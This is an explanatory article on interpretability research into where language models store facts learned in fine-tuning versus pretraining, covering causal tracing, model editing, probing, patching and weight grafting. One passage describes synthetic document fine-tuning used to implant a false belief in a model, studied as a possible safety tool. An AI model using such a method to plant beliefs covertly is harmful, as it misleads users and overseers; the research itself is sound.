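# Where language models store facts learned in fine-tuning, compared with facts from pretraining

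## Facts, weights and layers: what a reader needs to know

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To predict well, it has to learn facts. For example, a model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has stored something about France. A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of words, and others during fine-tuning, when developers train the pretrained model a little more on new text.

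Suppose a language model learned the capital of France in pretraining, from text that ends in 2024, when Francis was pope. After the cardinals elect Leo XIV in May 2025, the developers fine-tune the model on texts that name him as pope, and it then gets both the capital and the pope right. Where in the network is the new pope's name stored? It may be in the same parts as the capital of France, and the model may retrieve it by the same steps, but neither is guaranteed. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) use a newly elected pope to pose the same question in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.

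AI assistants can give outdated answers. In late May 2025, journalists from public broadcasters asked several assistants "Who is the Pope?" for the European Broadcasting Union's study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as pope, although he had died on 21 April, and Copilot's answer included the date of his death.

### One prompt on its way through the model

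A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a fully open 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and 36 layers. Suppose "The capital of France is" splits into five tokens, one per word. The model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, then passes the five vectors through the 36 layers in order. Each layer adds something to every vector. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream.

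A layer does its work in two steps. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. At "is" it can bring in information from "France", but at "France" it can bring in nothing from "is", which comes later in the text. Then the feed-forward layer, or MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. (The name is unfortunate, since a feed-forward layer is only one part of a transformer layer.) If h is the vector that enters a layer at some position, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes the two steps like this, apart from a rescaling that they leave out:

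h′ = h + Attention(h, and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both steps only add to the vector, so the vector that leaves layer 36 is the starting vector plus 72 separate contributions, and a researcher can examine each one individually. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel between components, so anything that layer 10 computes about France can affect layer 30 only through these vectors.

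In its basic form the feed-forward step is

MLP(h′) = W₂ · σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ lengthens the vector, to 12,288 numbers in the K2 model. The function σ then acts on each number, typically suppressing negative ones, and W₂ shortens the result back to 4,096 numbers. The K2 models use a variant with an extra gate. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a model's parameters. Researchers often describe these layers as the model's store of facts.

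After layer 36, the model turns the vector at the final token, "is", into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For "Paris" to get the highest score, that vector must by the last layer contain information that singles out Paris. The model may add the fact to the residual stream at the subject tokens, here "France", and attention may later carry it to "is". This is called enrichment. Or the model may retrieve the fact only at the final token, which is recall in the narrow sense.

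A layer's number shows how deep it is in a model only if the reader knows the total number of layers. The four models that Nief and colleagues studied have 16, 18, 32 and 48 layers. Layer 12 is three quarters of the way up in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, but one quarter of the way up in GPT-2 XL, which has 48. Layers in different models can be compared by relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of all layers.

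### Weights and activations

The entries of matrices such as W₁ and W₂ are the model's weights. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same for every prompt. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes from the weights and a particular prompt. A fact therefore persists in the weights and appears in the activations when the model processes text that calls for it.

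ChatGPT did not confirm that Pope Leo existed until a writer for the National Catholic Register told it to look him up online. The search added his name to the text the model was processing but did not change the model's weights, so a new conversation without a search would have the same gap.

A fact's location can mean either the weights that store it or the activations where it becomes readable. Suppose fine-tuning changes some weights in layer 5, but the name "Leo XIV" becomes readable in the residual stream only at layer 20, after the layers in between have processed what layer 5 added. A researcher who looks at weights will report layer 5, a researcher who looks at activations will report layer 20, and both will be right. Activation patching works on activations, replacing an internal vector in one run of a model with a vector from another run or layer. Weight grafting works on weights,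 putting selected fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model. It uses the weight delta, which is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning.

### How a fact gets into the weights

Pretraining starts from an untrained network. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable, then repeats this on more text. The K2 Team pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 22 trillion tokens. Many developers then add a stage of mid-training, which has the same objective but uses more carefully chosen text. For the largest K2 model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens. A pretrained fact is one that a model learns during its original large-scale training, including mid-training on this scale.

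Full fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller body of text and can change every weight. A fine-tuned fact is one the model learns during this further training.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weight matrix W as it is and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product adds a correction. For an input x the output becomes

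y = Wx + BAx

*BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and that developers can merge BA into W when training ends. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 20, A has 20 rows and B has 20 columns, and together they have about 164,000 entries, roughly 1% as many. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that the method can reduce the number of trained parameters more than a hundredfold.

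The developer also chooses which matrices get a correction, and that choice can partly determine where new facts are stored. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), for example, applies corrections to only two of the matrices in each attention component, so fine-tuning leaves the feed-forward weights unchanged.

In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes many documents that treat a chosen claim as true, and researchers fine-tune on them to implant the claim as a belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, for example one where bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the true figure is 350 °F). A model uses the description to draft news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, then critiques and revises them.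 The researchers train with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts, because without the web texts the trained model tends to bring up the claim when nobody has asked about it. The implanted claim still counts as a fine-tuned fact, since ordinary gradient training put it there.

Unlike fine-tuning, model editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT compute a targeted change to chosen weights, so that a given subject leads to a new answer, and write the change in directly. Researchers choose where to put the resulting edited fact, so a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that training would have stored it there.

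### Single facts and chained facts

Most studies write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Catholic Church, pope, Leo XIV). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model must produce the object. This format makes facts easy to count and test, but it leaves out much of what people would call knowledge, such as how to do something or why an event happened.

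A two-hop question requires two facts, linked by a bridge entity that the question doesn't name. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model needs the facts (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), so the bridge entity is John Lennon. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) studies the harder version, in which the model must answer in one pass through its layers, without writing out the bridge entity. The task is easier if the model can write "John Lennon" first, because it can then treat the problem as two easy questions in a row.

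Asking where the pope was born is also a good test. A model that can use the news about the new pope should answer Chicago, but one that has only learned to complete a sentence about him may still answer Buenos Aires, where Francis was born.

### Four comparisons, and why they matter

Pretrained and fine-tuned facts could differ in four ways. They could be stored in different layers and components. The model could also recall them differently, relying more on enrichment for one kind and more on retrieval at the final token for the other. One kind could have more redundant storage, which means that the same fact is present in several layers or components and each can support recall alone. Finally, the facts could differ in how well they connect to related knowledge, that is, whether the model can combine them with other facts or only repeat them.

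Where a model stores a fact matters to developers because it can affect whether a correction lasts. If a developer corrects a model's answer about who is pope, the next round of training may undo the correction by heavily changing the weights that store the new name. The old answer, "Francis", may also return if a second copy of it remains intact.

Where a fact is stored may also limit whether the model can reason with it, because a single pass runs through the layers in only one direction. If the name of the new pope becomes available at layer 30, but the layers that look up birthplaces are around layer 15, the model gets the name too late to look up his birthplace in that pass. For this reason, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, test whether a model has memorized facts separately from whether it can use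 them. They train a model on which protein an embryo expresses and on which drug targets that protein, then ask it which drug targets the protein that the embryo expresses.

AI safety researchers are interested in implanting facts on purpose. Slocum and colleagues think control over a model's beliefs could be a safety tool, but only if the model treats the implanted claim as real knowledge. They count a claim as real knowledge if the model applies it in indirectly related tasks (such as writing the program for a smart oven), maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally similarly to true statements.

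### What differs besides timing

Pretrained and fine-tuned facts almost always differ in more than when the model learned them. If a model stores the capital of France in a different place from the name of an invented film's star, the difference could come from any of several causes other than timing.

One difference between pretraining and fine-tuning is how often the model sees a fact. In pretraining, a model surely saw the capital of France a great many times, though the exact number is hard to know, and it may have seen an obscure fact only a handful of times. In fine-tuning, the researcher chooses the number. Nief and colleagues wrote about ten short texts for each invented film and ran through the training set ten times, so the model saw each fact at most a hundred or so times. Fine-tuning on the cake-baking claim used 40,000 documents.

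This tends to correlate with how varied the wording is. In pretraining text, Paris appears in travel guides, court rulings and football reports. The film texts come from templates in which only the names and details change, and half are one-line questions or statements such as "A new movie stars X and Y." Synthetic documents are somewhere in between.

The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, differs too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak pretraining rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. For fine-tuning models of about a billion parameters, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists selected rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the film experiments used 2 × 10⁻⁵. These fine-tuning rates are 13 to 40 times lower, but it isn't obvious which stage changes the weights more in response to a single fact, because the batch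 sizes also differ. Each Instella update averages over 4,096 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or up to nearly 17 million tokens, so a sentence about one fact has little effect on it. The film experiments used batches of four short texts. LoRA rates, such as the 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, apply to the small added matrices and aren't directly comparable with the pretraining or fine-tuning rates above.

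Finally, a fine-tuned fact may involve an entity that is new to the model or one it learned about in pretraining. Nief and colleagues varied this with three datasets. One put real actors in invented films, one invented the actors too, and one reshuffled real actors among real films, which contradicted what the model had learned before. Dai and colleagues questioned the models before fine-tuning to make sure the facts were new. The new pope is a mixed case. The pretraining data of a model from 2024 included a great deal about the papacy and may have mentioned Robert Prevost as a cardinal, and the model already answers "Francis" when asked who the pope is.

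## How a fact from pretraining is stored and recalled

To tell whether fine-tuned facts are stored in an unusual place, we need to know where pretrained facts are usually stored. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model gets from a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" to the correct answer, "Apple". Its description of this process, together with some earlier work, has become the standard account.

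If the name is split into two tokens, "Beats" and "Music", neither identifies the company alone. In the first few layers, attention copies information from "Beats" to "Music", the last subject token, so that the vector there represents the whole name. Feed-forward layers then add attributes of the company to this vector. The model can't use the words "is owned by" at "Music" because they come later in the text, so it adds many attributes, including the owner. Meanwhile, attention carries information about the relation to the final token, "by". In later layers, attention at "by" uses the relation to pick the owner out of the vector at "Music" and adds "Apple" to the vector from which the model predicts the next word.

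This route consists mainly of enrichment. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls a version of this account canonical, but also lists refinements, such as the finding that several mechanisms contribute additively to an answer.

### A feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

The idea that feed-forward layers store facts comes from a way of rewriting their formula. Each row of the first matrix, W₁, is a vector of the same length as the residual stream. Call it a key, k. The matching column of the second matrix, W₂, also has that length. Call it a value, v. Leaving out the bias terms, the output of a layer with n such pairs is

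MLP(h) = σ(k₁·h) v₁ + σ(k₂·h) v₂ + … + σ(kₙ·h) vₙ

The product k·h is large if the incoming vector h matches the key, and σ turns it into a coefficient, usually zero or close to zero for a poor match. The layer therefore adds up its values, each weighted by how well the input matches the corresponding key. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which are something else.)

As a small example of how this can produce a fact, suppose the vectors have only three numbers, which are the scores of "Paris", "Lyon" and "London". At the token "France", the incoming vector is h = (1, 0, 2), so "London" has the highest score. The layer has three key-value pairs, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero.

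| Key | Key · h | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | (2, 3, 0) | (6, 9, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 6) |
| (0, 1, −1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0, 9) | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (10, 9, 6). Adding this to h gives (11, 9, 8), so "Paris" is now ahead. No single value in the table favours "Paris". Of the two active values, one favours "Lyon" and the other "London", but their sum favours "Paris".

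Most of the time, real layers seem to produce their output by combining many values. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In every layer, for at least about 68% of inputs, the token ranked highest by the layer's output was not the top token of any single value.

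To find out which text activates the keys, they sampled ten keys from each layer and retrieved the 25 training passages that matched each key best. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for each of the 160 keys. In layers 1–9 most patterns concerned wording, such as passages that end in "substitutes". In layers 10–16 they more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows. The values matched the keys only in the upper layers. From layer 11 on, the share of values whose top-ranked token was the actual next word in the key's best-matching passage rose to 3.5%, which is small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

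This work showed that feed-forward layers can hold associations between patterns and words, but it did not yet address facts with a subject and a relation. Researchers needed interventions on factual prompts to argue that a model uses these associations to answer questions.

### Causal tracing and its peak layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced such an intervention, which they call causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching and requires three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject tokens, and the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle". In the last run they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer.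 The effect of that vector is

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with the vector restored) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

They applied this to 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL already knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27%. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token recovered up to 8.7 of those points. The effect peaked at layer 15 (the sixteenth layer, since the paper numbers them from 0), a third of the way up. The peak at the subject was a new finding, while the strong effects of vectors at the final token in the last layers were expected, because the model's answer is computed from them.

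The restored vector is a running total of attention and feed-forward outputs, so its effect could come from either. Restoring the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored runs of ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points when the run was centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the final token, attention mattered more, recovering about 8 points when the run was centred on layer 32, two thirds of the way up the model.

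A further experiment tested whether recall needs the feed-forward layers at the subject token. The researchers restored the clean vector at a given layer but froze all feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference. The low-layer vector evidently identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the answer, which the feed-forward layers between the low and higher layers have to add.

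From this Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in a middle range recall what the model knows about a subject. They also conjectured that any one layer in the range could store any given fact equally well. Their editing method, ROME, puts this to use. It treats W₂ as a table that maps a key k\*, computed from the subject, to a value v\*, chosen so that the model gives the new answer. The new matrix is

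Ŵ = W₂ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W₂k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other associations small. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for plain fine-tuning of a single layer.

Some cases differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive vectors were at "Windows", not at the last token of the name. The overall pattern was similar in GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers), but attention in the first layers played a larger part at the last subject token. Other researchers have since questioned how well causal tracing locates storage.

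### Following the fact to the final token

Causal tracing identifies which vectors matter, but not when information moves between tokens. To find out, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to chosen earlier tokens in their 2023 study. They used about 1,200 facts for each model and blocked attention over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. The final token therefore appears to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

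They then looked at what the subject's vector contains by the time the final token reads from it. They scored the vocabulary against the vector, as a model does at its last layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, in layer 22 of GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. Removing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. Much of the enrichment therefore happens in lower layers than Meng and colleagues had emphasised.

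The answer is rarely prominent in the enriched vector. Its average rank in the vocabulary was about 1,000, so the model has to select it from many candidates at the final token. In GPT-2 XL, attention did this more often than feed-forward layers. For 68.2% of the prompts, attention in at least one layer added a vector to the final token that raised the right answer's score more than any other token's, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers.

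Some of the heads that select the answer also seem to store facts. A head is one of several parallel units within an attention component, each with its own weights. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head directly linked a subject token to the answer. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24–45 of 48. So if fine-tuning put a fact into attention weights in the upper half of a model, that location alone wouldn't distinguish it from a pretrained fact.

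### Newer models

Models released after GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) don't all behave the same way. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-based models, but finds that factual associations in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews the editing and probing literature and still finds strong evidence that feed-forward layers are one place where facts are stored.

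In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) report the most detailed recent test, using 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To find out when the answer is ready, they took the vectors at the subject tokens after a given layer and passed them unchanged to all later layers, so that the subject received no further processing. Llama 3.1 8B still answered correctly if processing stopped after layer 4.6 of 32 on average (about 14% of its depth), and Qwen3 8B after layer 8.0 of 36 (about 22%). Both are much earlier than the peak in GPT-2 XL, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

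They also searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject. At every layer outside the set, they substituted vectors from a prompt about somebody else, such as Bill Gates. No single layer retrieved the fact. The necessary path averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the starting vector as one step, and it skipped layers in 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen.

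When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a second path for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much later, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and layer 18.1 in Qwen. Pretrained facts therefore seem to have a good deal of redundancy, which is the baseline for judging fine-tuned facts. But two paths needn't mean two copies in the weights, since both may use some of the same layers. Hochman and colleagues also point out that the model may not use the later path when it runs without intervention.

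### How recall develops during pretraining

The studies so far examined finished models. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch, with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, to watch it acquire facts. The training text consisted of biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer. The biographies stated the attributes in random order, with wording from 25 templates per attribute. For each person, the researchers kept five of the templates for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing sentences.

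They measured knowledge by how well the model predicted the attributes, and compared this with the best a model could do knowing nothing about individuals. For example, there were 800 possible birthplaces, and a model that knows only this can give each city a probability of 1 in 800, for a loss of ln 800, or about 6.7. A lower loss requires some knowledge of the person.

The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned which attribute values occur and how often, which brought it to the no-knowledge level. It then stayed at that level for a long plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to learn who was born where only after the plateau.

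The model must have changed internally during the plateau, even though its predictions didn't improve. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the change was in its attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on each earlier one. To test this, they trained a reference model and saved copies of it at various stages. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but at every step replaced the new model's attention patterns with those that one of the saved copies computed for the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else, including its feed-forward weights.

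The new model had no plateau and began learning facts almost at once when given patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau helped more than earlier ones. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, near the start, were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model paid little attention to names and more to the surrounding words, which show whether a city or a university comes next. A model can use those words to guess a typical value, but not to learn facts about a particular person.

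The likely explanation is that attention affects which parts of the model an error corrects. When the model gets a birthplace wrong, the error signal passes backwards through attention to earlier tokens. If the position that predicts the birthplace attends strongly to the name, the signal reaches the feed-forward layers at the name, and they can store the association. Otherwise it spreads over irrelevant tokens. Consistent with this, attention from the predicting position to the name rose throughout the plateau.

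Zucchet and colleagues used a very small model and uniform text, so the phases may be much less distinct in a large model that learns thousands of things at once. Their order still matters for fine-tuned facts, because a pretrained model already has attention circuits for recall. In their fine-tuning runs, the attention patterns hardly changed. The model could learn a new fact just by adding an association for those circuits to use, and we would then expect it to recall the fact in the same way as pretrained facts.

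In a large model, the circuits seem to keep changing long after the model can recall facts. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, along with the finished model, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. For 160 facts, they traced each predicted token back through the components that contributed substantially to it. They sorted these components by whether they help with most tokens, with subjects and answers, only with the answers of one relation, or only with the answer of a single fact.

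The heads involved in recalling a pretrained fact change during training. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. General heads appeared first and remained fairly stable. A general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role from one checkpoint to the next, usually about 21 billion tokens later, while a head specific to one fact had a 48% chance. The fact-specific heads in the finished model and in the last checkpoint before it, almost 1.9 trillion tokens earlier, had an overlap of 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

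The feed-forward layers looked steadier. All 32 were active throughout, mostly in general roles, although many shifted towards particular relations around when accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they applied a stricter threshold to feed-forward layers than to heads and treated each layer, which contains thousands of neurons, as one unit. Measuring whole layers would miss changes in individual key-value pairs.

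### Whether post-training moves pretrained facts

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions and behave like an assistant, a stage called post-training. If this moved existing facts around, it would be hard to say where a pretrained fact is stored in any model that people use. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning and versions that had gone through all stages of post-training.

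Researchers asked base and post-trained versions of language models whether each statement in a pair was true, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". While a model processed the false statement, they replaced one vector at a time with the corresponding vector from the true one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". This showed which layers and tokens influenced each model's answer. In both the base and the post-trained versions, the influential vectors were at the subject, the object and the last token.

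Across seven datasets, the correlations between the maps of base and post-trained Llama models ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. For Mistral they were at least 0.967, except for one of −0.08, where the fine-tuned model did so badly that it tended to call false statements true. The researchers set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, which makes high correlations somewhat easier to get. But the strongest sites were clearly in the same places before and after post-training.

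The content of the vectors changed more than their location did. Vectors from the base model almost always worked when Du and colleagues patched them into the post-trained model, but patching in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to preserve the old representations of facts and add new ones that the base model can't use.

Because most of these statements had nothing to do with post-training, Du and colleagues repeated the test with statements taken from the fine-tuning data itself. The correlations between the base and fine-tuned models were again above 0.99 for both families. However, their examples include where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, which the base models almost certainly knew already. The test therefore shows what happens to a pretrained fact when fine-tuning repeats it, but not where fine-tuning stores a fact that is new to the model.

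## How researchers locate a fact, and what each method can show

Suppose a 32-layer model has learned the new pope's name in fine-tuning, and a researcher reports that the name is "in layer 20". This could mean four things. The name may be readable there, meaning that the researcher can recover it from the layer's activations. The layer may be necessary, meaning that the model can't give the name without it. It may be sufficient, meaning that copying only its new weights into the pretrained model is enough for that model to give the name. Or it may only be writable, meaning that a researcher can put the name there, whether or not training did. A layer can pass one of these tests and fail the others, and no single method tests all four.

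### Linear probing

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, go through a typical case. They gave Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, questions paired with true or false answers. At the last token they recorded the output of every head, a vector x of 128 numbers. For each head they then fitted a logistic regression:

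P(the answer is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The weights w and bias b are parameters of the probe. If the probe also does well on questions outside its training set, the attention head's output contains information that separates true answers from false ones.

To probe for facts, a researcher needs many facts of the same type, such as the birthplaces of hundreds of people, because a probe with 128 adjustable numbers can fit a handful of examples by chance. Repeating the probe at every layer shows the earliest layer where the birthplace can be read.

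The model may never use the information a probe detects, and the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the fact. Probing shows where information is available, which is only weak evidence about which weights supplied it.

### Activation patching and causal tracing

Patching tests whether the model uses a vector. The causal tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL put clean vectors into a damaged run, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call denoising. Noising puts a vector from a damaged run into a clean one. Denoising shows whether a vector is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising shows whether the vector is necessary to keep the answer, but neither result implies the other.

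The vectors that patching identifies also depend on how the two runs differ. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identifies vectors that carry information about the landmark, while patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation identifies vectors that carry information about the language. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer such pairs of prompts to the random noise used in the original causal tracing, partly because the results depend heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes still give the right answer.

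A vector that restores the answer when patched in may only carry what an earlier layer supplied. Nief and colleagues add that patching overwrites whatever the vector already contained. This makes it hard to tell whether a component retrieves a fact or only passes it on.

An experiment by Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, shows how easily patching could mislead. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M on the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the capital after "- Capital of X:". When they replaced the vector at the last token of the failing prompt with the one from the working prompt, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. Replacing the vector at the country's name did nothing.

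Vectors from prompts about other facts also helped, so the improvement doesn't show that the model keeps the capital at the final token. Adding a single fixed direction to the vector brought accuracy to 92.1%, and a direction built from prompts about birth years did almost as well. Such a direction can't contain the capital of any particular country. It seems to supply the kind of request the model needs to look the capital up.

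The same experiment shows that a result about where a fact is stored applies only to the kind of prompt the researchers tested. The model had clearly learned the fact, but a search for necessary components would find nothing with the list prompt, because the model fails to answer that prompt correctly even with every component intact.

### Two copies of one fact

Redundant storage can make the tests for necessity and sufficiency give opposite results. Suppose the 32-layer model chooses between two names by their scores at the final token. Before fine-tuning, "Francis" scores 5 and "Leo" scores 0. Fine-tuning changes layers 10 and 20 so that each adds 8 to the score of "Leo". The table compares this with a case where each of the two layers adds only 3.

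| Layers with fine-tuned weights | Score of "Leo" if each adds 8 | Answer | Score of "Leo" if each adds 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 16 | Leo | 6 | Leo |
| 10 only | 8 | Leo | 3 | Francis |
| 20 only | 8 | Leo | 3 | Francis |
| Neither | 0 | Francis | 0 | Francis |

When each layer adds 8, either layer's change is enough for the model to recall the name. Inserting either change into the pretrained model produces the new answer, and only removing both from the fine-tuned model loses it. A researcher who removes one change at a time sees no difference in the answer and may wrongly conclude that neither layer stores the name. When each layer adds 3, recall needs both changes, so removing either one loses the answer and inserting either one alone does not produce it.

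Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to an OR gate, which needs at least one active input, and an AND gate, which needs both. In an OR circuit, denoising finds both copies and noising misses them, while in an AND circuit only noising finds both parts. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of circuit is present has to run both tests and remove components both individually and together.

It also helps to measure more than accuracy. If the model chooses only between these two names, the probability of "Leo" is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is its lead in score over "Francis". With both strong copies, the lead is 11 and the probability is 99.998%. With one copy, the lead falls to 3 and the probability to 95.3%, so the loss is visible in the scores even though the answer is the same.

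The effects of layers in a real model don't simply add up, because when a researcher disables one component, a later one may partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the disabled component looked much less important than it was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, also lists redundant circuits among the reasons patching can mislead. It recommends relying on several results together, for example that patching restores a behaviour, ablation (disabling the component) destroys it, and both effects hold for new examples.

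### Resetting, grafting and freezing weights

For a fine-tuned fact, researchers can intervene on the weight delta itself. Nief and colleagues write a model with some fine-tuned and some pretrained weights as

θ̃ = θ_pre + γ ∘ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

Here θ_pre and θ_ft are the weights before and after fine-tuning. The mask γ is 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and 0 for each weight that keeps its pretrained value, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Resetting starts from the fine-tuned model and changes some ones to zeros, while grafting starts from the pretrained model and changes some zeros to ones. So resetting layers 1–10 of 32 produces the same model as grafting layers 11–32. If this model still recalls the fact, the changes in layers 11–32 are sufficient and those in layers 1–10 are unnecessary.

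Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models such as LLaMA 3 8B on invented countries, their capitals and the animals each capital is famous for. They then undid the weight changes from fine-tuning in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on up to the last, testing the model on simple and multiple-choice questions as they went. They also did this in the other direction, starting from the last layer.

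Resetting layers in both directions can reveal redundancy. If the model has strong copies of the fact in layers 10 and 20, resetting from the bottom removes the answer only at layer 20, and resetting from the top removes it only at layer 10. If the model needs both layers, the answer disappears at layer 10 from the bottom and at layer 20 from the top. With a single copy, it disappears at the same layer in both directions. A researcher who resets only from the bottom can't tell a single copy in layer 20 from copies in both layers 10 and 20.

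Nief and colleagues also let the mask vary with the token position. For example, the model can use fine-tuned weights while it processes the subject and pretrained weights everywhere else. Grafting weights this way leaves the rest of the computation running, whereas patching replaces its results. The researchers graft a chosen set of positions, then separately graft everything outside that set. If the chosen set restores the answer and the rest doesn't, the set is sufficient and necessary. If both restore it, the model has more than one way to produce the answer. They count an answer as correct if the right token is among the model's top five, because a partly grafted model often ranks common words such as "the", or another way of splitting the name into tokens, above the right token.

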